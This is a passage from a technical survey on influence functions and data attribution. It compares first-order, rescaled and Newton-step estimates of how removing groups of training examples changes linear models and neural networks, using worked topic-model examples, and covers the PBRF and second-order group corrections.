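| ESC-50 | Tell natural from artificial sounds | 512 | 1,600 | 0.32 |
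| CatDog | Tell images of cats from dogs | 2,048 | 9,600 | 0.21 |
| AutoTruck | Tell images of cars from trucks | 2,048 | 9,600 | 0.21 |
| Dogfish | Tell images of dogs from fish | 2,048 | 1,800 | 1.14 |
| Enron | Detect spam | 3,294 | 4,137 | 0.80 |
| IMDB | Tell positive from negative film reviews | 512 | 40,000 | 0.01 |

The main comparison used the first five datasets. For each way of choosing groups, Rubinstein and Hopkins formed 40 groups, ranging from 0.1% to 5% of the training set. Some groups consisted of a random example and its nearest neighbors, measured on all features or on a single one. Others were random, or came from the examples with the largest estimated influence. There were three target functions. Two were the predicted probability of one class and the loss, each summed over a set of test examples. The third was the loss on the whole training set, including the removed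 examples.

The rescaled estimates were close to both the Newton step and retraining on nearly every dataset, with some visible errors on ESC-50. The first-order estimates were usually too small. On CatDog, where the rescaled estimates remained accurate, the first-order estimates also ranked the groups incorrectly, because the relationship between estimated and actual effects depended on how the researchers had chosen the groups.

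Rubinstein and Hopkins use these results to explain why the first-order estimate usually ranks groups well, a question the 2019 study left open. They suggest that most examples have similar leverages, and so similar multipliers, whereas on CatDog the leverages seem to have varied more between groups. This explanation applies only to groups for which the rescaled estimate is accurate.

On random subsamples of IMDB, the first-order and rescaled estimates were similar when examples greatly outnumbered parameters. With fewer examples, the first-order estimate became much less accurate, while the rescaled one stayed mostly accurate. Rubinstein and Hopkins also varied the strength of the penalty on large parameters, using Dogfish. The two estimates agreed under a strong penalty, whose curvature remains after any removal, but only the rescaled estimate was accurate under a weak one.

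Each neighbor group contains similar examples but doesn't cover a whole topic. Five percent of Dogfish is 90 images, so removing the 90 nearest neighbors of one dog image still leaves many other dogs in the training set. With thousands of features, even two dog images may overlap only slightly in the relevant sense.

### When the removed examples overlap

A theorem in the same paper bounds the gap between the rescaled estimate and the Newton step when different examples barely overlap. In linear regression, the overlap between two examples is the absolute value of their cross-leverage. If δ is the largest overlap between any two different examples and h is the highest leverage of any example, the theorem applies to groups of at most (1 − h)/(2δ) examples. Its error bound grows with the square of the group's size.

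For linear regression with independent Gaussian features, δ is roughly √d/n, so the guarantee covers groups of up to about n/√d examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. With CatDog's dimensions, this is about 210 examples, or 2% of the data. Rubinstein and Hopkins calculate that an earlier theorem for the first-order estimate, by Giordano and colleagues, covers only about n/d² examples, which is less than one here.

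In the topic model, on the other hand, the overlap is complete. The 99 examples are identical, so every leverage and every cross-leverage is 0.01. The theorem therefore applies to at most 0.99/0.02, or 49, of them. Removing all 99 takes away 99 of the 100 units of curvature, and their gradients sum to −0.99, so the two methods give

Newton step: −0.99/(100 − 99) = −0.99

Rescaled estimate: 99 × (−0.0001)/(1 − 0.01) = −0.01

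The Newton step is exact because the loss is quadratic. The rescaled estimate is the sum of the 99 leave-one-out effects and is hardly better than the first-order estimate in this model.

| Topic examples removed | First-order estimate | Rescaled estimate | Newton step and actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.000100 | −0.000101 | −0.000101 |
| 10 | −0.00100 | −0.00101 | −0.00111 |
| 50 | −0.0050 | −0.0051 | −0.0100 |
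| 90 | −0.0090 | −0.0091 | −0.0900 |
| 99 | −0.0099 | −0.0100 | −0.9900 |

Even with the exact weight from the Newton step, a linear approximation of the loss would underestimate the rise in loss on a new text about the topic by a factor of about 50. Rubinstein and Hopkins avoided this second error in their main results by calculating the target directly from the predicted parameters, although the choice made little difference in their experiments.

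Overlap also causes large errors on less artificial data. Huang and colleagues prove a simple case for a line through the origin, in which two neighboring outliers move farther and farther from the other points. Removing either outlier then has almost no effect because the other still determines the slope, so the sum of the two effects approaches zero. Removing both generally changes the slope by an amount that does not approach zero.

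The ten clustered outliers in the earlier example of a reversed slope behave the same way. When Huang and colleagues searched for the ten most influential points, both additive methods selected eight of the outliers and two ordinary points. The first-order method predicted a slope of 0.462 without these ten points and the rescaled one predicted 0.456, but refitting gave 0.279.

Huang and colleagues found a larger failure in 65,539 measurements of gene activity in the mouse brain. The regression related one gene's activity to that of a second gene, whose activity was zero in 99.5% of the measurements, so a few hundred points determined most of the slope. Removing 172 points, or 0.26% of the data, lowered the slope from 0.536 to −0.003. But with a limit of 656 points, both additive methods predicted that the slope would fall only to 0.451. Refitting without the group they selected gave a slope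 of 0.355. Rescaling made no visible difference because no single point had enough leverage to matter by itself.

Removing points one at a time and refitting after each removal did find the 172 points. Each refit updates the curvature, so the scores of the remaining outliers rise as their neighbors are removed. This method took about 75 seconds in the timing test with 75,000 points, compared with 0.05 seconds for the additive version. Hu and colleagues prove that it can still fail on repeated examples, because the first point it removes may be outside the most influential group.

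These difficulties arise in the search for an unknown group. If the group is known, as when a developer wants to remove every text on a topic, a linear model needs only one Newton step, which requires one matrix inversion. The rescaled estimate saves computation mainly when there are many groups to compare.

### How the errors grow with the size of the group

In *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (ICML 2026), Rubinstein and Hopkins study how far the estimated parameters are from the retrained ones, and not only the error in the prediction for one target.

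Earlier guarantees for the Newton step assumed that the loss on the remaining data has curvature above some fixed level over a wide range of parameters, often everywhere. Unpenalized logistic regression violates this assumption because its curvature shrinks exponentially as the parameters grow. Rubinstein and Hopkins instead require enough curvature only near the point where the Newton step ends. They first bound the gradient at that point, using how much the Hessian changes along the step. If this gradient is at most a and the curvature is at least c everywhere within a distance of a/c, the loss has a minimum within that distance. For a convex loss, this minimum is the retrained model.

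They then apply the theorem to logistic regression with d independent Gaussian features, removing k of the n examples. The table shows how the distances grow, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The worst case is the set of k examples for which the distance is largest.

| Distance between parameter vectors | Random set | Worst-case set |
|---|---|---|
| Newton step and retraining | kd/n² | (k² + kd)/n² |
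| Newton step and first-order estimate | (k√(kd) + d√(kd))/n² | (k² + d√(kd))/n² |

When k doubles, the Newton step's error for a random set also doubles. In the worst case, the kd term doubles but the k² term, which dominates once k is larger than d, quadruples. In the gap between the two estimates, the k√(kd) term grows by a factor of about 2.8 and the d√(kd) term by a factor of about 1.4. The worst-case gap also has a k² term, which quadruples.

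If the gap between the first-order estimate and the Newton step is much larger than the Newton step's error, the first-order estimate must be further from the retrained model. Rubinstein and Hopkins show that this happens when d is much larger than k, for both random and worst-case sets. By the same formulas, the Newton step is also more accurate for random sets when k is much larger than d. For worst-case sets with k much larger than d, the gap and the Newton step's error both grow like k²/n², so the theorem does not establish that the Newton step is more accurate.

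For random sets, the parameter change is on the order of √(kd)/n, and the first-order estimate has a relative error of roughly k/n + d/n, where k/n is the removal fraction and d/n is the average leverage. The rescaled estimate corrects for leverage but leaves the error from the removal fraction, because a random removal reduces the curvature in every direction by a fraction of about k/n.

Rubinstein and Hopkins therefore propose multiplying the rescaled estimate by n/(n − k) as well. They prove that this "doubly rescaled" estimate has errors of about the same order as the Newton step's for both random and worst-case sets. In experiments, they removed random examples from IMDB and from a synthetic dataset with 65,536 examples and 512 features. On both datasets, the Newton step and the doubly rescaled estimate were much more accurate than the other two estimates, especially for large removals.

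The second factor, n/(n − k), does not help when we remove a whole topic. Suppose the topic has 99 examples in a training set of 9,900. Removing a random half of the data removes about 50 of them, and the doubly rescaled estimate of the change in the weight is −0.0101, while the actual change is −0.0100. If we remove only the 99 topic examples, n/(n − k) is just 1.01, and the estimate is again −0.0101, but the actual change is −0.99.

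This does not contradict the worst-case theorem, which assumes that both k and d are far below √n. For a million training examples, √n is 1,000, or 0.1% of the data. A topic that makes up 1% of the data has 10,000 examples, ten times √n. None of the six datasets in the earlier tests meets the condition on d. IMDB comes closest, but it has 512 features, and the square root of its 40,000 examples is 200.

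The Gaussian features also exclude isolated topics, because they spread the curvature almost evenly across directions. The full data supply on the order of n units of curvature in every direction, while any k examples supply at most about k + d units, up to logarithmic factors. Even the worst-case set therefore removes only a small fraction of the curvature in any direction, whereas in the topic model, removing 1% of the data removes 99% of the curvature in one direction.

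Rubinstein and Hopkins expect their formulas for random sets to hold even when k and d are a constant fraction of n. For worst-case sets, they conjecture that the Newton step's error has an extra term of k²d^(3/2)/n³. They also conjecture that the step keeps its advantage as long as k is far below both d and n^(2/3). For a million examples, n^(2/3) is 10,000, which is the size of the 1% topic. But these conjectures still assume Gaussian features, so they do not cover a topic whose examples are the only ones that constrain a direction.

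## What influence estimates measure in neural networks

In regularized linear models, the first-order estimate is usually accurate for removing a single example but inaccurate for removing many similar examples together. In many neural networks, the estimates do not predict the effect of removing even a single example, so correcting the extrapolation from one example to a group would not be enough.

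### How agreement varies with the network

Koh and Liang's 2017 paper included one success with a neural network, a small image classifier with 2,600 parameters. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) tested whether influence functions also worked on other networks.

"Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile" first reports experiments on networks small enough for an exact Hessian, trained on Iris, a dataset of measurements of 150 flowers. The experiments compared the estimated and actual effects of the most influential sixth of the training examples on the test example with the highest loss. Each actual effect came from removing one training example and continuing training from the existing parameters for 7,500 steps. For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.97 with weight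 decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it considerably.

For larger image classifiers, Basu and colleagues took the 40 training images with the greatest estimated influence on a test image and removed them one at a time. The table shows the rank correlations for the test image with the highest loss. The VGG and ResNet networks are much deeper than the first two.

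| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, no decay | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, no decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

With weight decay, agreement falls with depth on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, however, three of the networks scored higher without weight decay. Agreement also depends on the choice of images. For a test image with a median loss, ResNet-50 scored only 0.09 on CIFAR-10 even with weight decay. In the small network, agreement was much worse for training images with low estimated influence than for the most influential ones.

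Each figure in the table comes from one test image and 40 removals, so some of the variation may be due to chance. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times and found no significant effect of depth or width. But they retrained only the last layer after each removal. The loss is convex in that layer's parameters, so their test avoids much of the difficulty of deep networks. On larger image classifiers, they found that agreement fell sharply as the number of parameters grew.

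Epifano and colleagues attribute at least part of the apparent fragility to the validation procedure. In one comparison, the rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was about 0.85 for two networks, although the estimates followed the actual effects closely in one and deviated widely in the other. They also tracked the loss on a test example during retraining. On Iris the loss settled smoothly, but on MNIST it jumped, which suggests that the network had left its original minimum, and an influence estimate describes only the neighborhood of that minimum.

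### Five differences between an estimate and retraining

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argue that the estimates mostly answer a different question from the one that retraining answers. They deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time, from a range of models. For each deletion they started with retraining from scratch and changed the procedure in five steps until it became the influence estimate:

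1. **Warm start.** Retraining from scratch begins at the network's initial random parameters, but an influence estimate describes changes near the trained ones. The new procedure therefore begins at the trained parameters. In a strongly convex problem both starting points lead to the same minimum. A large network has many minima, and the starting point affects which one it reaches.
2. **Proximity.** A network's Hessian often has zero or negative eigenvalues, so practitioners add a positive constant λ to its diagonal, which they call damping. This has the same effect as adding a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ′ − θ‖² on the distance between the new parameters θ′ and the trained ones θ.
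3. **Non-convergence.** Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. If training then continues without one example, most of the change reflects the extra training and has little to do with the example. Bae and colleagues replace the training loss with a similar one that the trained parameters already minimize.
4. **Linearization.** The estimate follows a straight line from the trained parameters. This is the error that accounts for the failures in linear models.
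5. **Solver error.** The Hessian of a large network is too big to invert, so an iterative algorithm approximates the result.

At each step, they measured how far the network's outputs on the training data moved. Some of the average distances were:

| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearization | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Diabetes | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
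| Two-layer network, FashionMNIST | 2.97 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.74 | 14.33 | 11.41 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.43 | 4.06 | 4.94 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Small transformer, Penn Treebank text | 57.93 | 30.76 | 61.68 | 5.00 | 3.32 |

Distances are comparable within a row but not between rows, because the models have different kinds of output. Distances within a row cannot be added together, because one step can partly undo another. In every network, the first three steps account for most of the movement. Non-convergence was the largest step for the transformer, which trained for only ten epochs.

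Linearization error is tiny here because each deletion removes one example among thousands. When Bae and colleagues removed between 10% and 90% of the training data from a two-layer network, the linearization error rose sharply and the warm-start gap also grew. Removing a group from a neural network therefore adds the extrapolation error seen in linear models to gaps that already exist for single examples.

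### The proximal Bregman response function

The procedure after the third step, before any linearization, defines the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Let yᵢ(θ′) be the network's output on example i with parameters θ′. If m is the deleted example, the PBRF is the θ′ that minimizes

(1/n) Σ Dᵢ(yᵢ(θ′), yᵢ(θ)) − (1/n) ℓₘ(θ′) + (λ/2)‖θ′ − θ‖²

The sum runs over all n training examples, including the deleted one. Each Dᵢ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the loss at a new output y lies above the tangent to the loss at the old output y₀:

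Dᵢ(y, y₀) = ℓᵢ(y) − ℓᵢ(y₀) − ∇ℓᵢ(y₀)ᵀ(y − y₀)

This divergence is zero at the old output and, for a loss that is convex in the outputs, never negative. With a squared loss of ½(y − label)², it equals ½(y − y₀)², so it depends only on the distance from the old output y₀, not on the label. With the cross-entropy loss used by most classifiers and language models, minimizing the divergence amounts to training on the old model's predicted probabilities instead of the true labels.

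The middle term subtracts the loss on the deleted example, so the objective favors parameters that do worse on it. The last term is the damping penalty, which keeps the parameters close to the trained ones.

Without the middle term, the trained parameters θ minimize this objective, even if training stopped early. Its curvature at θ is exactly G + λI, where I is the identity matrix and G is the Gauss-Newton Hessian. G includes the curvature of the loss as a function of the outputs but omits the curvature of the outputs as functions of the parameters. The omitted part contributes nothing to the PBRF objective's curvature at θ because each divergence has zero slope at the old outputs.

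Now let the weight of the middle term grow from zero to 1/n. By the same differentiation that produced the original influence formula, the parameters initially move in the direction

(G + λI)⁻¹ gₘ

where gₘ is the gradient of the loss on the deleted example. Practical influence methods for neural networks compute or approximate this expression. It is an exact derivative of the PBRF, as *Steering by Influence* (2026) also emphasizes, so only the linearization and solver errors separate the estimate from the PBRF. Retraining from scratch differs from the estimate by the three larger gaps as well.

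The correlations fit this explanation. Bae and colleagues compared estimated changes in test loss with the changes measured in five networks trained on a tenth of MNIST. The rank correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.12 for retraining from scratch, from −0.51 to 0.58 for retraining from a warm start, and from 0.52 to 0.99 for the PBRF. With only 20 deletions per network, chance can easily produce a correlation of 0.2 in either direction, but it cannot explain the overall difference between the three methods.

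These results look much worse for influence functions than the 0.87 that Basu and colleagues found for their small network. One likely reason is that they removed the images with the greatest estimated influence and started from the trained parameters, while Bae and colleagues removed random images, most of which probably have very small effects.

### Why one example is hard to measure

Very small effects are hard to measure as well as predict. A single example has a weight of 1/n in the average loss, which is 1/150 for Iris and 1/60,000 for MNIST. As n grows, the noise from random initialization and data order does not shrink in the same way.

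Basu and colleagues had this problem on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images. For each of two test images, they removed 50 influential training images one at a time and trained for two more epochs after each removal. The correlations between the changes in loss and the influence estimates were below 0.15. They then trained for two more epochs without removing anything. The loss on one test image fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066, changes that could easily hide the effect of removing one image.

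Reliably measuring the effect of removing one training example may require averaging over many training runs, as a rough calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose the test loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, and removing one example changes the average loss by 0.0001. Comparing R runs with the example and R runs without it gives a standard error of 0.01 × √(2/R). Reducing that error to half the effect takes 80,000 runs of each kind. If removing 100 similar examples changes the average loss by 0.01, eight runs of each kind give the same relative precision.

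Basu and colleagues therefore suggested measuring the influence of groups in large models. The effect of a coherent group is easy to measure but hard to estimate. For instance, removing the whole topic from the topic model causes a change that would stand out from training noise, but the first-order estimate misses nearly all of it. The effect of a group whose members have opposing effects is harder to measure, because the total may remain small.

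Some researchers have changed the target instead. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a proposal by Mlodozeniec and colleagues to predict how removing data shifts the whole distribution of trained models. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) lists sensitivity to training randomness among the reasons researchers increasingly question leave-one-out effects as a target. The paper compares language models trained with and without whole sets of sentences.

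### More accurate inverses and Bayesian estimates

Recent work on better estimators has also mostly moved away from single removals. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces ASTRA, an algorithm that reduces the solver error. ASTRA starts from the solution given by the popular EK-FAC method and improves it over a few hundred iterations. EK-FAC approximates the curvature one layer at a time and makes further assumptions about its structure, which leave a bias that more computation cannot remove.

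The evaluation used the linear datamodeling score (LDS) on 100 random halves of the training data, which took 1,000 fine-tuned models for GPT-2 alone. ASTRA scored about 0.5 in many settings, and averaging the estimates from several trained models often raised this to 0.6. For the image classifier ResNet-9, the averaged ASTRA estimates scored 0.6, compared with 0.25 for ordinary EK-FAC estimates.

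These scores show that influence estimates contain information about actual retraining, not only about the PBRF. Training on a random half of the data leaves out thousands of examples, and averaging over runs removes much of the noise that obscures the effect of a single deletion. The scores also suggest that solver error matters more than its small share of the five-part split implies. That split measured how much the outputs moved in total, whereas the LDS depends on differences between subsets.

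Much of ASTRA's advantage comes from directions in which the loss curves only slightly. Iterative solvers converge slowly in these directions, and stopping them early acts like extra damping. Wang and colleagues found that leaving out these directions lowered the LDS considerably. Damping of strength λ multiplies the estimated shift in a direction with curvature σ by σ/(σ + λ), so it hardly affects strongly curved directions but can nearly eliminate the shift in flat ones. A topic that appears in only a few texts may contribute little curvature to the average loss, in which case heavy damping could hide its influence.

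Kreer and colleagues' Bayesian influence function estimates influence without inverting the Hessian. It repeatedly perturbs the trained parameters, using noisy training steps that stay near the original values, and measures the covariance between the loss on a training example and the target function across these perturbations. If the covariance is positive, removing the example should raise the target. The method can capture some of the curvature that a first-order estimate ignores, and in simple models its leading term is the ordinary influence estimate.

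On ResNet-9, the Bayesian method matched EK-FAC and did slightly better with smaller training sets. It did worse on Pythia-14M, a small language model, which Kreer and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of sampling parameters in language models. Both comparisons used random subsets. The method also penalizes distance from the trained parameters, as damping does, so it still describes models close to the existing one. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) compares Bayesian and damped estimates with the effects of removing single examples, but only in a toy model.

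Metagradients, derivatives taken through the entire training run, avoid the assumption that training has converged; a later section covers them.

### Whether the PBRF is the right target

Bae and colleagues propose the PBRF as an alternative gold standard to retraining. It gives developers of influence methods a well-defined quantity to approximate, even for a network that has not converged. Bae and colleagues also consider the effect of extra training a nuisance that an influence estimate should exclude. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) adopts the same interpretation for large language models.

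In this view, many uses of influence functions do not require a match with retraining. Bae and colleagues tested one such use, finding mislabeled images, by giving random labels to 10% of a small MNIST training set. They ranked the images by self-influence, the estimated effect of removing an image on that image's loss. The top 20% contained more than 80% of the mislabeled images, whether ranked by influence estimates or by the PBRF.

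This result is useful, but it does not test whether influence scores predict the effect of removing data. A wrong label usually produces a large loss and a large gradient, and self-influence grows with the gradient. Self-influence scores can therefore find mislabeled images without accurately predicting what would happen after retraining. The experiment also compared the rankings only with random inspection.

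Kreer and colleagues instead call retraining the gold standard, because data attribution is meant to guide decisions such as which data to filter out. A developer who claims that a model would lack some ability without certain texts is predicting the result of a different training run. A close match with the PBRF shows that an estimator solves its own optimization problem well, but it doesn't test the developer's claim.

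Bae and colleagues continued training twice from the same parameters, once with all the data and once without one example, and took the difference between the results. This cancels much of the effect of training for longer. On four datasets, the rank correlation of this difference with influence estimates ranged from 0.52 to 0.75, compared with −0.14 to 0.57 for ordinary warm-start retraining. So the estimates partly predict the effect of leaving an example out of further training, but both runs start from a model that has already seen that example.

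### A model that has already learned the topic

That starting point is a serious problem when the aim is to predict a model that never saw a topic. To delete a group, the PBRF objective subtracts the loss on every example in it. For each deleted example, the divergence and the subtracted loss combine into

−∇ℓᵢ(y₀)ᵀ(y − y₀)

plus a constant. All that remains is a push on the output in the direction that raises the loss, and its strength is the size of the gradient at the old output. If the model fits every text on the topic perfectly, these gradients are zero and the PBRF leaves the model unchanged. Retraining from scratch would produce a model that had never learned the topic. Real models rarely fit their data perfectly, but the better a model has learned the topic, the weaker the push to forget it.

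The divergences on the remaining data also preserve the topic's influence. Suppose a language model uses what it learned from chemistry papers to predict words in medical articles. Retraining without the chemistry papers might make those predictions worse. The PBRF objective penalizes any such change because it compares the new predictions with those of a model trained on the chemistry papers.

Damping can keep a topic in place even when the model has converged and the loss has only one minimum. Take the topic model again, with 9,900 training examples in total and the damping of 0.001 that Bae and colleagues used in most experiments. Their objective averages the loss over examples, so this damping adds 9,900 × 0.001 = 9.9 units of curvature to the 100 units in the total loss. Treating the weight penalty as part of the training loss, the changes in the topic's weight are:

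| Topic examples removed | Retraining | PBRF | Damped first-order estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.000101 | −0.000092 | −0.000091 |
| 99 | −0.990 | −0.091 | −0.009 |

When one example is removed, the first-order estimate is within 1% of the PBRF and about 10% below the actual effect. When the whole topic is removed, retraining lowers the weight from 0.99 to 0, while the PBRF lowers it only to 0.90 and the first-order estimate only to 0.98. Retraining divides the summed gradient by the remaining curvature, which is 1. The PBRF adds the damping and divides by 1 + 9.9, and the first-order estimate divides by 109.9.

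Even an estimator that matched the PBRF exactly would therefore recover only 9% of the actual change in this case. The same caution applies when researchers use the PBRF to score methods that correct for interactions within a group.

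## Corrections for interactions between the removed examples

The first-order influence estimate relies on two linear approximations, one of how the parameters depend on the data weights and one of how the target function depends on the parameters. Researchers have tried to correct each of them. Another approach keeps the first-order shifts but splits the removed group into clusters and multiplies each cluster's shift by its own factor.

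In the main experiments of the papers that introduced them, all of these corrections predicted group effects better than the first-order estimate did, but none of those experiments removed a whole topic. In the topic model, adding one more term to either straight line recovers almost none of the missing effect.

### Curvature that leaves with the group

Suppose the loss is quadratic. When the examples in S have lost a fraction t of their weight, the remaining curvature is H − tHₛ, and the parameters have moved by

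t (H − tHₛ)⁻¹ Σ gᵢ

Let u = H⁻¹ Σ gᵢ be the first-order shift. Expanding the expression in powers of t and setting t to 1 gives

θ₋ₛ − θ = u + H⁻¹Hₛ u + (H⁻¹Hₛ)² u + …

The first-order estimate keeps only u. Each further term multiplies the previous one by H⁻¹Hₛ, which reflects how much of the curvature the removed examples supply. The full series sums to the Newton step. Hu and colleagues prove the same correspondence for linear regression, where expanding the parameters to order k in the data weights is equivalent to keeping the first k terms of such a series.

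In the topic model, removing k of the 99 examples makes each term in the series k/100 times the previous one. The table shows how much of the actual change in the weight θ the series recovers.

| Topic examples removed | One term | Two terms | Ten terms | Terms needed for half the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 100% | 1 |
| 50 | 50% | 75% | 99.9% | 1 |
| 90 | 10% | 19% | 65% | 7 |
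| 99 | 1% | 2% | 10% | 69 |

Adding one term to the estimate makes it nearly exact when a tenth of the topic's examples are removed, but hardly helps when all of them are. This term accounts for interactions between pairs of removed examples, because it combines the curvature of one with the gradient of another. The next term accounts for interactions among triples, and so on. When 99 interchangeable examples are removed, most of the effect comes from interactions among dozens of them.

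Basu, You and Feizi (2020), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, stop after two terms, but they follow a slightly different path. As the removed examples lose weight, the remaining ones gain weight, so that the total stays constant. If p is the removal fraction, their estimate is

θ₋ₛ − θ ≈ [(1 − 2p) u + H⁻¹Hₛ u] / (1 − p)²

The derivation leaves out third derivatives of the loss, so the estimate, like the Newton step, ignores any change in curvature as the parameters move.

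Rescaling the weights helps with random groups. Suppose k of the n training examples are removed, a fraction p = k/n, and they supply a fraction a of the curvature in some direction. The Newton step then multiplies the first-order shift in that direction by 1/(1 − a). The series that Basu and colleagues use starts at 1/(1 − p), and each further term is (a − p)/(1 − p) times the previous one. A random group supplies about the same share of the curvature as of the data, so a is close to p and the first term alone is nearly right. That term contains the factor n/(n − k), which Rubinstein and Hopkins later used in their doubly rescaled estimate.

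A topic can have a small share of the data and a large share of the curvature. If the 99 topic examples belong to a training set of 9,900, then p is 0.01 and a is 0.99. With the penalty counted as one more training example, the formula predicts a change of −0.0199, and the first two terms of the plain series predict −0.0197. The actual change after retraining is −0.99. The starting factor would be exact if the training set consisted only of the 99 examples and the penalty, because the topic's share of the data would then equal its share of the curvature.

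Basu and colleagues tested their estimate on logistic regression, using synthetic data and MNIST. They removed random groups or groups from a single class, then retrained the model. They measured the Pearson correlation between the estimated and actual effects, mainly on the loss of one misclassified test example. On MNIST, the extra term nearly always raised the correlation by more than 40% when random groups made up more than 36% of the data. For single-class groups, it raised the correlation by at least 15% at every group size.

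These gains must come from the removed curvature, which differs between groups, because the factor 1/(1 − p) is the same for all groups of a given size. But a higher Pearson correlation does not show that the predicted effects have the right magnitude. The largest single-class groups also had only 3,500 images, about 60% of the MNIST images of one digit, so many similar images stayed in the training set.

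For a neural network with two hidden layers, the second-order estimate was only marginally better than the first-order one. With 10% to 50% of MNIST removed, both estimates were too small, and neither correlated significantly with the results of retraining.

Basu and colleagues also used their second-order formula to search for the most influential group in a synthetic dataset. The groups they found had larger estimated effects than those chosen by adding first-order scores. However, they estimated these effects with the same formula, so the comparison does not show that removing their groups would change the model more.

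The extra term increased the average computing time on MNIST from about 17 to 28 seconds per group. For a single known group in a linear model, a full Newton step is the better choice.

### Curvature of the target function

Heo and colleagues leave the parameter estimate alone and correct the other straight line. They expand the target function to second order around the trained parameters:

f(θ₋ₛ) − f(θ) ≈ ∇f(θ)ᵀu + ½ uᵀH_f u

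Here H_f is the Hessian of the target function, and u is still the first-order shift. This shift is the sum of the members' separate shifts, uᵢ = H⁻¹gᵢ, so the new term is half the sum of

κᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀ H_f uⱼ

over all pairs of removed examples, including each example paired with itself. If removing either of two examples moves the parameters in a similar direction, and the target curves upward in that direction, κ is positive. Removing both then raises the loss by more than the sum of the separate estimates. If the two removals move the parameters in opposite directions, κ is negative and the combined rise is smaller than the sum.

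For logistic regression, Heo and colleagues derive a formula that relates κ to the labels of the two examples. Let q be the predicted probability that an example belongs to class 1, y its label (0 or 1), and x its features. For examples a and b,

κ = (qₐ − yₐ)(q_b − y_b) xₐᵀ M x_b, where M = H⁻¹ H_f H⁻¹

The last factor measures how similar the two examples' features are, counting only differences that matter to the target. The other two factors are the examples' prediction errors. An error is negative for label 1 and positive for label 0, so the product of the two errors is positive when the labels agree and negative when they differ.

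Two similar pictures of dogs, both labeled as dogs, are therefore redundant, so adding one helps less when the training set already contains the other. A picture of a dog and a similar-looking picture of a fish are complementary, because together they show the classifier where the boundary between the classes lies. Heo and colleagues extend the formula to neural networks by replacing the features with the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters. In three image classifiers, average κ was lowest for pairs of different classes with similar-looking images and highest for pairs within one class.

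In the topic model, take as the target the loss ½(θ − 1)² on a text about the topic. Removing the 99 examples shifts the estimated weight by −0.0099, and the target's second derivative is 1. The two terms are

0.01 × 0.0099 + ½ × 0.0099² = 0.000099 + 0.000049 = 0.000148

The actual rise is 0.49995. The correction increases the estimate by half, but the estimate is still nearly 3,400 times too small because the correction measures the target's curvature along a shift that is 100 times too short.

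For a quadratic target like this one, the correction gives the same answer as calculating the loss directly at the estimated parameters, which Koh and colleagues had already tried in 2019. For other targets, it approximates that calculation. The pairwise form lets researchers compute each example's shift once and then compare many groups without running the model again for each. Heo and colleagues do not include the direct calculation among their baselines, so their experiments do not show how much accuracy the approximation loses.

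### Tests on deliberately similar groups

The experiments by Heo and colleagues are closer to the removal of a topic than most tests on neural networks. They used six combinations of dataset and model:

- logistic regression on MNIST
- a small neural network on each of MNIST, FashionMNIST, Concrete and Parkinsons (the last two are regression tasks)
- the image classifier ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10

For each combination, they picked 50 training examples at random and formed a group around each one from the examples with the most similar model outputs. The groups had 400 members, or 100 on the smaller Concrete dataset. They then retrained from scratch without each group and measured the change in the average loss on held-out data.

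The Spearman correlation between first-order estimates and actual effects ranged from strong on MNIST to nearly zero on the hardest combinations. The target-side term gave the highest correlation on all six combinations, raising it by as much as 0.67. Noise is unlikely to explain the largest gains, because chance correlations across 50 groups have a standard deviation of about 0.14 and both estimates were compared with the same retrained models.

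A likely reason for the improvement is that the average held-out loss is fairly flat around a well-trained model. The gradient term is then small and can have either sign, while the curvature term grows with the distance the removal moves the model. Removals that move the model far in any direction usually increase the held-out loss more, and the first-order estimate can miss this.

On the same groups, adding the correction by Basu and colleagues to the first-order estimate gave unstable results. Adding it to the target-side estimate either changed the correlation little or lowered it substantially. Heo and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the training loss. When a loss has many minima, the retrained parameters need not change smoothly with the data weights, so their second derivative with respect to those weights may be of little use for predicting the effect of full removal. The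 held-out loss is a smooth function of the parameters, so its second derivative is more reliable.

The experiments measured only how well the estimates ranked the groups. They also removed less than 1% of the image datasets, and 400 images with similar outputs are a small part of any class, so most of the similar data remained.

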